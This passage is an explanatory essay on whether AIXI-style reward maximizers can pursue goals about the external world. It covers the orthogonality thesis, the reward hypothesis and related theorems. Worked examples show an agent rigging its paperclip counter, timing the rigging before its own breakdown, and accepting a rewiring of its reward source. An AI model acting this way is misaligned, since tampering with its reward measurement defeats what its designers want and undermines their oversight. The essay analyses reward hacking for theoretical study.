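# Whether reward-maximizing universal agents can pursue goals about the external world

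## Universal agents, reward signals and the orthogonality argument

A universal agent is an idealized agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected value. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an input that includes a number called the reward signal, and it chooses its actions to maximize the expected total reward over its lifetime. No computer can run AIXI. It is a theoretical limit that specifies precisely what an agent with unlimited computing power would do in a world it knows nothing about beforehand.

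The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent agent can have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Defenders of the thesis have offered AIXI as proof that such agents are possible, since a designer can attach its reward to anything. Critics reply that AIXI pursues only the reward number and would seize the source of that number if it could. The two sides disagree about whether an agent of this kind can have goals about the external world or only about its own inputs.

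### From the loop to the formula

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The running record of actions and percepts is the history. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes percepts on another. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Whatever happens in the world without showing up in a percept happens on the environment's work tape.

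The agent and its environment are symmetrical until Hutter adds a reward. He adds it because people will be part of the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. Rewards can be rare, as in a series of chess games where the agent might get 1 for each win and 0 at every other move. The agent therefore has to maximize the sum of its future rewards, because it would play very bad chess if it maximized only the next one.

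The simplest case is an agent that already knows its environment, in the form of a program *q* that turns actions into percepts. For each way of behaving, one can run the agent against *q* for its lifetime of *m* cycles and add up the rewards. If there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are finitely many ways of behaving, and the best is the one with the largest total reward. Hutter finds this result unremarkable because knowing *q* makes the problem trivial.

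An agent in an unknown world does not know *q*. AIXI therefore treats every environment program as a hypothesis and gives it a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. These weights form the universal prior, which Hutter adapts from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. The weight is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Short programs represent simple worlds, so the prior formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler worlds more weight.

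AIXI learns by eliminating programs. It discards any program that, given the agent's actions so far, would have output different percepts from the ones the agent received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that random environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. To value a policy, AIXI multiplies the policy's total reward in each remaining program by that program's weight and adds up the results.

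One complication remains. The agent will see things on the way and can react to them, so a rigid list of actions would waste information. For the last cycle AIXI works out the best action for each thing that might have happened by then. For the cycle before, it works out which action leads, averaged over the percepts that might follow, to the best of those last choices, and so on back to the present. Chess programs search in a similar way, with the opponent's best reply in place of the average. Written out in order of time, the rule for the action $a_k$ in cycle *k* fits on one line:

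$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *o* and *r* are the observations and rewards, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program *q* with the agent's actions as input. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs that would output this sequence of percepts, including the past ones, so it excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already observed. The bracket adds up the future rewards in the sequence. The maxima choose the actions, and the sums that alternate with them average over the possible percepts.

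The bracketed sum of rewards is the only part of AIXI's formula that specifies a goal. The agent would weight hypotheses, eliminate those that contradict its observations, and plan ahead in the same way for any other goal. This is a large part of AIXI's appeal to people who think intelligence and goals are independent.

### How good AIXI is, and why nobody can run it

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average: no other agent gets a higher expected total reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The same average is used as a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, so AIXI is by definition the most intelligent agent in the sense of being best at collecting reward across many environments.

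The ranking also depends on the choice of the machine *U*, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Some choices give AIXI a prior that makes it act badly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI sticks to any given computable policy, as long as the policy's expected rewards do not fall too close to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this prior as a strong initial belief that any departure from the policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent therefore never departs from the policy and never finds out that the belief is wrong. This is probably only a minor problem for an argument that needs just one highly intelligent agent per goal, because its defender can pick a better machine. Still, "the best agent" always means the best agent under a particular prior.

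AIXI is also incomputable, meaning that no program can work out its actions in general. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, in its default form, AIXI cannot even be approximated by a procedure that runs indefinitely and eventually settles on the right answer. One reason is that when two actions are equally good either will do, but establishing that they are equally good is hard. Another is that the standard definition of value over an infinite future assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter change that definition and let the agent choose any action within a small margin of the best. Such a procedure can then approximate the agent, though one cannot know at any given moment whether the approximation is close yet. The paper also notes that for a fixed lifetime there are only finitely many policies, so the best one is a finite table and in that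 sense computable, even if nobody has a general method for finding it.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is by his measure at least as intelligent as any agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and runs for at most *t* steps per cycle. Its running time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. Even for a program length of 1,000 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. Cruder approximations are practical to run. Hutter reported in 2012 that one of them had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Methods that scale remain elusive, according to Genewein and colleagues.

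### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His thesis is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He takes no stand on whether a fully *rational* being would have to recognize moral facts and act on them. Even if such facts exist, an agent that is highly intelligent in his sense might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

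Bostrom allows for some weak constraints on which goals can go with which levels of intelligence. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His examples of possible final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, and maximizing the number of paperclips in the future.

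In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He adds two provisos. The goal must be of feasible complexity, which excludes one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, and it must not refer to the agent's own intelligence, which excludes an agent that wants above all to be less efficient. He thinks the low end of the intelligence scale needs no argument, since one can always make an agent stupider. He makes no claim about agents changing from one goal to another. The thesis is about which agents could exist, and he separates whether they could exist in theory from whether people could build them.

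AIXI is the existence proof for the theoretical case. If every measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, then AIXI given the matching signal is a supremely intelligent agent for each such goal.

AIXI's incomputability does little to weaken an argument of this kind. Bostrom speaks of logically possible agents, and he warns in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. A well-defined agent that has both great intelligence and a given goal is enough to show that the two are compatible, even if nobody could run it. Armstrong asks for slightly more, an algorithm that could be implemented in theory. AIXI is not an algorithm, but AIXItl is, though an extremely slow one, and it maximizes the same thing. Incomputability affects how well an agent predicts and plans but does not change what it maximizes. However, as Genewein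 and colleagues point out, AIXI considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses exclude any environment that contains AIXI, and it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

A more serious difficulty concerns what counts as a goal. Bostrom's examples involve sand grains and paperclips, which are things in the external world. An existence proof for his thesis has to show that agents can have goals about such things, but a reward signal is a number on the agent's input tape.

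### A paperclip maker with a counter

In one example, an agent's designers want paperclips. They cannot put paperclips on an input tape, so they install a counter and set the reward to one tenth of its reading. The counter resets each cycle and can show at most 10. The agent has two actions. "Make" runs a machine that produces 6 clips, and "Rig" tampers with the counter and produces none.

| Action | Clips made | Counter shows | Reward |
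|---|---|---|---|
| make | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| rig | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In AIXI's terms, an agent that knows all this has eliminated every program on which the two actions have other results. For a single cycle the formula compares 0.6 with 1, so the agent rigs the counter. Over 100 cycles it compares 60 with 100, and the designers end up with no clips where they could have had 600. The clips don't affect the choice, because they are on the environment's private work tape and the bracket contains only rewards. Armstrong's own rough test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that test, this agent's goal is a counter reading of 10.

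Ignorance protects the designers less than one might hope. Let the agent know what "make" does but be unsure about "rig": with probability *p* it works, and otherwise the counter shows 0. With one cycle left, the agent rigs only if *p* is above 0.6. With *m* cycles left it can try once and go back to making clips if the attempt fails, which is worth more than never trying whenever

$$p\,m+(1-p)\cdot 0.6\,(m-1) > 0.6\,m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{3}{2m+3}.$$

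For 100 cycles, the threshold is about 1.5 percent. If two programs are left, and the one in which rigging works is five bits longer than the other, the universal prior gives it a probability of 1 in 33, or about 3 percent. This is above the threshold, so AIXI tries rigging. Genewein and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which AIXI explores for as long as it expects the information to bring more reward later, and then stops.

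In 2012, Hutter thought AIXI would likely not hack its reward system, since doing so would lead to death and therefore little reward in the long run. That depends on how much reward each option earns. Suppose rigging also wrecks the agent's power supply, so that the agent stops working after 20 cycles of false readings. If rigging at once earns 20 and only making clips earns 60, AIXI will not rig at once. But with a known lifetime of 100 cycles, it can make clips for 80 cycles and rig for the last 20, which earns 68. Even if the threat of death keeps the agent from rigging, it makes clips for the sake of the readings it would otherwise lose. Hutter qualified his answer by citing Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who put the worry in general form with the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it.

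An agent that knew about the trick but went on making clips would earn 0.4 less reward per cycle in this environment, so the Legg-Hutter measure would rate it less intelligent than the rigger. The measure by which AIXI is supremely intelligent therefore cannot fairly assess an agent that prefers clips to readings. That requires something like Bostrom's broader notion of intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goals the agent has.

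### What a goal can be a function of

If putting rewards in the bracket leads the agent to rig the counter, something else might go there instead. A goal has to assign values to something, and there are three candidates.

The first kind of goal is a function of the agent's sequence of percepts. AIXI's sum of rewards is one example, and a preference for blue camera images would be another. Such a goal is input-directed, meaning that the right percepts satisfy it whatever causes them. Under any function that increases with the counter's reading, the paperclip agent's best action is to rig the counter.

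A goal can also be a function of the whole history, actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AIXI in its original form models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists. Such a function can make the paperclip agent choose "make" by giving it one point each time it does, but the agent would keep choosing "make" after the machine had run out of wire. The history records only what the agent did and saw, not the paperclips themselves.

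The remaining option is to define the utility function over the world that produces the percepts, or at least over the agent's model of it. Such a function assigns a value to what happens inside an environment program, for instance to the number of clips on its work tape. Applied to the true program, it gives "make" a 6 and "rig" a 0. This is how one would try to write down a world-directed goal, whose satisfaction depends on facts outside the agent whether or not the agent perceives them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes functions of this kind for agents that have to learn their model of the environment. The designers supply specifications that are meant to match the right objects once the model exists.

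Each of these classes contains the one before it. A program and a sequence of actions together determine the percepts, so any function of the percepts or of the history is also a function of the program and the actions. But some functions of the program and the actions are not functions of the history. For example, a program in which the counter works and 6 clips lie in the tray can produce the same history as one in which the counter has stuck at 6 and the tray is empty. No function of the history can then tell the two programs apart.

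In the formula, the bracket of rewards can stand to the left of the sum over programs because all the programs in that sum output the same rewards. The programs may differ in the number of clips, so a utility function that counts clips has to go inside the sum, where it takes a separate value for each program. Someone also has to specify which symbols on a program's work tape represent clips.

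## The view that a reward signal can stand for any goal

A reward signal seems to remove the need to specify which symbols in a program represent paperclips, because a device in the world counts the paperclips and the agent needs only the result. On this view, people can turn anything they can measure into a number, and a reward maximizer will then pursue the thing they measured.

### From a measurable goal to an ideal agent

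Armstrong starts by pairing any goal whose achievement can be measured with a reward signal. An agent receives the reward when it brings about the states of the world that the goal favours, and receives none when it fails to. Since AIXI is the best maximizer of any signal it is given, up to a finite constant, every measurable goal can be combined with the highest possible intelligence.

In a footnote to the word "measurable", Armstrong notes that measuring a goal raises the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a symbol or a number comes to refer to a particular thing in the world, but he sets it aside. The footnote is missing from the draft he posted online in 2012. One reader of the draft objected that AIXI can maximize only a sensory reward channel, not a utility function over a model of its environment. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction and promised to see what he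 could rescue. The published paper keeps AIXI as its leading example, and he may have added the footnote because of this exchange.

The paper also describes an ideal agent that involves no reward. In this thought experiment, a computer with unlimited power and a decent understanding of physics sits outside the universe and predicts the future. Armstrong compares it to Laplace's demon, the all-calculating intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. An obedient agent inside the universe has a measurable goal. The demon tells the agent which action best serves that goal, and the agent takes it. Together they make up an "ultimate agent".

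Neither AIXI nor the demon could exist in our world, so he imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent the task of designing and training an AI that could exist here and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. The super-agent finds the most effective design that physics and limited resources allow. If it can succeed, then an intelligent agent with those goals is physically possible, even though its designer is not.

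Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept claims he finds extraordinarily strong. They must hold that for some goal *G*, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. It follows that a designer with unlimited time and resources would fail to find one, as would a highly motivated human society with a million years to try, and that neither training nor evolution could produce one.

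Critics have also attacked the premise that AIXI is the best maximizer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that changing the universal Turing machine can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly, and that intelligence is therefore tied to embodiment and not independent of goals. But a defender can pick a better machine, as with the dogmatic prior, because one suitable agent per goal is enough. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, likewise says the thesis is only that at least one possible agent exists for a goal, not that every design suits every goal. It gives AIXItl as an example of a design whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data. If that is right, defenders of the thesis can no longer use their favourite example, but the thesis can still hold.

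### The reward hypothesis

The idea that reward can stand for any goal predates its use in this argument. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward), stated what he called the reward hypothesis. He proposed that maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives is a good way to think of every goal and purpose.

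Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which makes the bolder proposal that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. *Reward is enough* distinguishes this proposal, which concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues a reward, from the reward hypothesis, which concerns what rewards can represent. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff about the hiding places. A robot that maximizes the cleanliness of a kitchen has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and persuade children to make less mess.

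Silver and colleagues think that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals. A single number can combine several objectives with different weights, or reflect an attitude to risk. If nobody can put a goal into words, a person can look at the results and assign the rewards. They also expect many different reward signals to lead to similar abilities, and write that the ability to generate intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal". Their example is AlphaZero, a program that received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. The same method worked for Go, chess and shogi. This is good evidence that one way of learning can work with many reward signals, at least in board games, where the rules determine who has won.

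Outside board games, a goal can differ from its measurement. The squirrel's reward is food in one passage and satiation in another, which are equivalent only if eating is the only way to feel full. The robot's goal is sometimes cleanliness and sometimes a signal that measures cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection". A robot with the social skills to influence children could presumably influence the inspector too. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal, so a false reading would arguably not be a reward, but AIXI's formula would still add it to the total.

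### Which preferences a reward can express

Several researchers have since tested the reward hypothesis mathematically. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The environment has finitely many states and is Markov, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The reward function is Markov too, so it cannot depend on what happened earlier.

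They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no such reward can convey. In a small example similar to theirs, an agent alternates between a left room and a right room and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants it to use one colour on the left and the other on the right, and she doesn't mind which goes where. Let $y_R$ and $y_B$ be the rewards for pressing red and blue on the right. If the agent always presses red on the left, Alice needs blue on the right to earn more than red, so $y_B > y_R$. If it always presses blue on the left, she needs $y_R > y_B$, which contradicts the first requirement.

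In nearly every setting they tried, Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable policies that no reward function could express. They sampled sets at random in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. When a suitable reward function exists, their algorithm finds it efficiently.

AIXI does not have this problem. Alice could easily express the task by rewarding the agent for pressing a different colour from last time. That reward depends on the past, which the Markov assumption rules out but Hutter's framework allows, because an environment program can keep a record on its work tape. Wyeth and Hutter observe that results relating preferences to rewards typically depend on Markov assumptions that do not hold in AIXI's setting.

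A later analysis comes closer to that setting. The environments of Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, can depend on the whole history, and only the reward has to be Markov. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and ask which preferences a reward can represent. Their starting point is a set of four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

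- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

A preference that satisfies these axioms has a utility function *u* over histories, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. From there it is a short step to a reward. When step *t* follows history *h*, pay the agent the change in utility, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, where $h\cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. Over a lifetime that produces the history $h_n$, everything in between cancels:

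$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,u(h_i)-u(h_{i-1})\,]=u(h_n)-u(h_0).$$

The starting value $u(h_0)$ does not depend on what the agent does, so maximizing total reward is equivalent to maximizing utility. But whoever computes the reward has to remember the entire history.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two futures may leave the agent's preference between them unchanged, weaken it or erase it, but may not reverse it. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, represents a preference exactly when all five axioms hold. The two-room task violates the fifth because blue is the better choice on the right after the agent presses red on the left, but the worse choice after it presses blue there.

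Some goals cannot be expressed as rewards for other reasons. Bowling and colleagues show that maximizing one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit can violate independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals that involve incomparable values, such as justice and mercy on some accounts. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) both show that Markov rewards cannot express many tasks that have several objectives, involve aversion to risk, or are "modal", meaning that they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. This is again partly due to the Markov restriction. An agent that is risk-averse about its total winnings, for example, can have an ordinary utility function over histories, which the formula above turns into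 a reward.

Maximizing paperclips has none of these peculiarities. It involves a single quantity that can be added up, so the axioms don't rule it out. But these theorems concern preferences between policies or between histories, and the number of paperclips is neither. Bowling and colleagues do consider a designer who sees more than the agent and sends it rewards accordingly, which is close to how the orthogonality argument pairs goals with signals. Even then, the preferences concern what the designer observes. If two worlds look the same to the designer but contain different numbers of paperclips, they get the same rewards under the theorem.

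*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) still offers a way to defend the view. It argues that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, much as a sentence gets its meaning from what it refers to. A defender could then say that AIXI does not want a number any more than a speaker wants words. This seems right, since multiplying all rewards by ten would not change AIXI's goal. But Abel and Ho also note that an agent that receives only a stream of observations can only want to steer what it observes. The preferences behind AIXI's rewards are therefore about its inputs.

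### One environment or every environment

The claim that a reward signal can stand for any goal could mean that for every goal there is an environment in which the reward maximizer achieves it. It could also mean, more strongly, that for every goal there is an agent that pursues it in every environment. Pairing goals with signals supports the weaker claim, but an agent whose final goal is paperclips would have to satisfy something like the stronger one. Such an agent need not succeed everywhere, since there may be no wire to make paperclips from, but it should choose the actions it expects to produce the most paperclips.

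The paperclip maker shows how well the weaker claim can hold. Suppose its counter is perfectly reliable and nobody can rig it. If the agent makes $n_k$ clips in cycle *k*, its reward is $r_k=n_k/10$, and the bracket in AIXI's formula becomes

$$r_k+\dots+r_m=\tfrac{1}{10}\,(n_k+\dots+n_m).$$

Dividing by ten doesn't change which action is best. If this equation holds in every environment program that AIXI has not yet ruled out, AIXI acts exactly like an agent that maximizes paperclips, including in the experiments it runs and its plans for getting more wire.

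That is a strict condition, because the counter has to be reliable in AIXI's hypotheses as well as in fact. In the earlier example, the agent gave rigging a 1 in 33 chance of working, which was enough to make an attempt worthwhile. If the counter is in fact tamper-proof, the attempt fails and costs one cycle of production. An agent that maximized clips would never have tried. Over 100 cycles, with "make" and "rig" as the only actions, the two agents produce the following numbers of clips:

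| Counter | Agent's belief about rigging | Reward maximizer | Clip maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tamper-proof | knows that it fails | 600 | 600 |
| tamper-proof | 1 in 33 chance that it works | 594 | 600 |
| riggable | knows that it works | 0 | 600 |

An observer could not tell the agents apart by their behavior in the first case, but they have nothing in common in the last, even though the reward maximizer has the same formula in every case.

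A defender may reply that all goals depend on circumstances in this way. Armstrong's test is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If all those positions include a tamper-proof counter, the reward maximizer passes the test for clips as well as for counter readings. The test does not specify how different the starting positions have to be, so it cannot by itself rule out the defender's interpretation.

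Another passage in the same paper counts against that reading. Armstrong writes that a person with a gun to their head has the final goal of not getting shot, and that whatever the gunman orders becomes an instrumental goal. He argues that one could build such a gunman into an AI, as an internal monitor that punishes the rest of the system, and so widen the range of goals an AI can have. But if the victim follows the gunman's orders only as a means to not getting shot, then AIXI makes paperclips only as a means to getting reward.

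Abel and colleagues prove that, even when nobody can tamper with anything, some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. For example, a signal that stands for paperclips in one factory may stand for something else in another. They conclude that the designer has to know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. This creates a difficulty for an argument built on AIXI, because AIXI is meant to start without knowing its environment.

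### What the designed agent would pursue

The super-agent in the thought experiment has to build an AI that accomplishes the super-agent's own goals. If the super-agent is AIXI and its reward comes from a paperclip counter, it will rank designs by the counter readings they lead to. The best design is an excellent maker of paperclips if the counter can't be tampered with. Otherwise, it is a machine that rigs the counter and then guards it, because this yields more reward than making paperclips.

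The thought experiment might well yield a machine with a goal about the external world, because the counter lies outside the machine and the super-agent would gain nothing from a machine that only believed the counter showed 10. However, the goal would be a high reading on the super-agent's counter, and it would be much the same if the counter had originally measured sand grains.

The demon outside the universe would make a better designer. It calculates what happens to the paperclips without using a paperclip counter, so it has no reason to prefer a design that rigs one. But someone still has to tell it which arrangements of matter are paperclips, a problem Armstrong sets aside in a footnote. Also, the demon only predicts what will happen, and the goal belongs to the obedient agent inside the universe. Armstrong similarly argues that a human-level AI with goal *G* could be connected to an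 Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions. The human-level AI would ask about the results of each decision and choose accordingly. This is a plausible argument for the orthogonality thesis, but it does not show that a reward-maximizing universal agent can have goal *G*, because it does not involve such an agent.

One can repair the original version by changing what the super-agent is rewarded for. The super-agent would submit a design for an agent, and a testing program would run that design in many simulated factories, including some where the agent could rig the paperclip counter. The program would read the true number of clips from the simulation's memory, which neither the agent nor the super-agent could alter, and give the super-agent that number as its reward. AIXI would still care only about its reward, but once it had learned how the reward was calculated, its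 best move would be to submit an agent that makes paperclips even where it could rig the counter. A single environment with a reliable signal would then be enough to produce an agent that serves the goal across many environments.

This repair also requires someone to write a routine that recognizes paperclips in each simulated factory, however differently the simulations represent them. The logic has a gap too, because a perfect search finds the best design there is, which may not be any good. Armstrong concludes only that the designed agent can exist if the super-agent can succeed. A sceptic could answer that every intelligent design would rig the counter. That answer is incomplete for the simple factory with two actions, where a trivial program that always chooses "make" produces 600 clips and any agent committed to rigging produces none. But that program is not intelligent, and it would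 go on choosing "make" after the wire had run out.

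## The view that all reward maximizers want the same thing

Critics of the idea that a reward signal can stand for any goal argue that all reward maximizers want the same thing, which is reward. Suppose one copy of AIXI has its reward signal connected to a counter of paperclips, and another has its signal connected to a counter of staples. If a reward signal can stand for any goal, the first is a paperclip maximizer and the second is a staple maximizer. The critics point out that both copies run the same formula, which contains neither paperclips nor staples, and that they differ only in the wiring outside them.

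### Identical code, different surroundings

The two copies are interchangeable on the first day. If someone had swapped them the night before, each would have made whatever its new factory counted.

After a few years the copies differ only in their histories and what they have learned from them. The paperclip copy knows a great deal about wire, and the staple copy about strips of steel. In AIXI's formula, the history only determines which programs remain. The bracket $r_k+\dots+r_m$ is the same after every history, so experience changes the copies' beliefs without giving either a new goal.

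This step matters because identical code does not always mean identical goals. Two copies of a chess engine might read the values of the pieces from different files, so that one would sacrifice its queen for a knight and the other wouldn't. We could reasonably say that the copies have different goals, since the program uses the file to rank positions. AIXI has no such file. Its only data are its history, which it uses as evidence about the world and never as an instruction about what to prefer.

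An offer to change the wiring shows the difference. The paperclip copy makes 6 clips per cycle and receives a reward of 0.6. Someone offers to connect its reward signal to a staple counter instead, with the same reward per item, and to give it a machine that makes 9 staples per cycle.

| Choice | Clips in 100 cycles | Staples in 100 cycles | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 600 | 0 | 60 |
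| accept | 0 | 900 | 90 |

AIXI accepts. An agent whose final goal was paperclips would compare 600 clips with none and refuse, however good the staple machine was.

The copies still want different things in one sense. Each maximizes the number on its own input tape, so different events would satisfy them, and they would compete for a power supply that could run only one of them. But the same would be true of two copies that were both wired to paperclip counters, so this difference has nothing to do with clips and staples. It gives each machine its own goal, but the defender of the orthogonality thesis wanted one machine to have a goal about clips and the other a goal about staples.

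He might reply that surroundings often do settle what a device is for. Two identical thermostats in two houses keep two different rooms at 20 degrees, and nobody objects that they are doing the same thing. This is partly right, but if someone holds a candle under one of the sensors, the thermostat will turn off the heating while the room gets colder. People attribute this to the thermostat's simplicity, since it has no model of candles. AIXI would have a hypothesis about candles, and it would light one if that were the easiest way to get a good reading. So the usual link between a sensor and the room, though a safe guide to what a simple device does, doesn't reliably predict what a highly intelligent one would do. This is a problem for an argument that depends on the highest possible intelligence.

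### A dispute about AIXI's sense data

Some of these points came up in a 2012 online debate about whether people could build advanced AI as a tool, like a navigation program that shows the route and leaves the driving to the user. One participant used AIXI to make the idea precise, since few other proposals for general intelligence have an exact formula.

His opponent answered that the formula could not even represent the purpose he had in mind. AIXI adds up the predictions of an enormous number of programs. One program might model the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields and a third as something no person would recognize, and the designers do not know what the symbols in any of them stand for. They know only that each program predicts sense data. The quantity that AIXI maximizes is therefore a function of its sense data, of which the reward is one part. A designer can easily replace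 the sum of rewards with any other function of the sense data, but no such replacement will make AIXI maximize a quality of the external universe. He considered specifying an agent that does so an unsolved problem, even for a very simple universe and with unlimited computing power.

The first participant doubted that the problem was so special and thought programmers had dealt with this sort of difficulty many times. His example was navigation software, which also works from limited inputs and does calculations that mean nothing to most people, yet makes good predictions about real roads and displays them on a map. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AIXI's hypotheses include every program, in formats nobody chose, while people entered the roads into the navigation software themselves and chose the format, so they know which database entries are roads.

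Another participant drew a much bolder conclusion. He argued that weighing all possible models is the ideal way to reason under uncertainty, so an agent that strives to reason as correctly as possible may be unable to care about any real-world goal. He suggested looking for a general proof of impossibility. He also thought AIXI was an embarrassment for people who worried about paperclip maximizers, because the one design for a very powerful agent that they had looked at was most likely incapable of caring about the real world. In his view, AIXI might be indifferent to whether people live or die, but not in the way a paperclip maximizer is. He thought anyone who had considered this result unlikely should trust their own methods less.

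The opponent dismissed this as probable nonsense, and the inference has a gap. A utility function that counts the clips inside each program doesn't change the programs' weights, so an agent could have one without reasoning any worse. AIXI lacks a rule for counting the clips in each program, but nobody has shown that correct reasoning rules out having one. AIXI also isn't a random sample of the possible designs. Hutter built the reward in on purpose, so it is unsurprising that AIXI pursues it.

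The critic conceded that a real agent has limited computing power and cannot simulate everything down to the quarks. It would need connected models at several levels of detail, one of them coarse enough to contain paperclips. He thought that Newtonian mechanics might well be part of any such model. If so, limited agents might find it easier than AIXI to have goals about ordinary objects. His opponent disagreed, arguing that an agent with limited power would use fewer kinds of model, but that there could still be many and nobody could list them in advance, just as nobody before the twentieth century could have listed quantum fields.

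The dispute does not affect a more modest claim: AIXI as Hutter defined it does not have paperclips as its final goal, and no change to the reward's source will give it that goal. This weakens the existence proof, but it isn't a reason to think that no intelligent agent could have such a goal.

### How different goals about inputs can be

The critics' claim that all reward maximizers want the same thing may be true, but it doesn't cover every universal agent. As the opponent remarked, AIXI can maximize any function of its sense data, so a universal agent need not be a reward maximizer. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) defines an agent with prior beliefs about its environment and a utility function that assigns a number to each infinite sequence of percepts, without giving reward any special role.

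Agents of this type can have different preferences about nearly everything they perceive. One could prefer high counter readings, and another could prefer a counter that always shows 4. A third could want its camera image to be blue, and a fourth could want the digits of pi on its input tape. If each percept is a single bit and an agent lives for ten cycles, there are 1,024 possible percept sequences. The number of ways to rank them from best to worst, without ties, has 2,640 digits.

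The agents would also behave differently. If all four gained control of their inputs, the first would feed itself tens, the second fours, the third a blue image, and the fourth a calculation that never ends. The fourth could always use more computing power, while the second could do this with just a piece of tape over the display.

Even reward maximizers can differ slightly from one another. One with a lifetime of 10 cycles will turn down an investment that pays off after 50 cycles, while one with a lifetime of 1,000 may accept it. Their code differs, even if only in one number, so the argument from identical code doesn't apply to them.

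A version of the orthogonality thesis therefore still holds, in which more or less any input-directed goal can be combined with the highest intelligence. Bostrom's example of calculating the digits of pi might almost fit this version, since the agent's inputs could display the digits. The goal of counting the sand grains on Boracay does not fit, because a picture of a beach would do just as well.

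### The delusion box

In the examples so far, an agent cheats by tampering with a particular counter or camera. A general treatment has to cover any kind of tampering, as well as agents with other utility functions. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives such a treatment by adding one imagined device to Hutter's framework.

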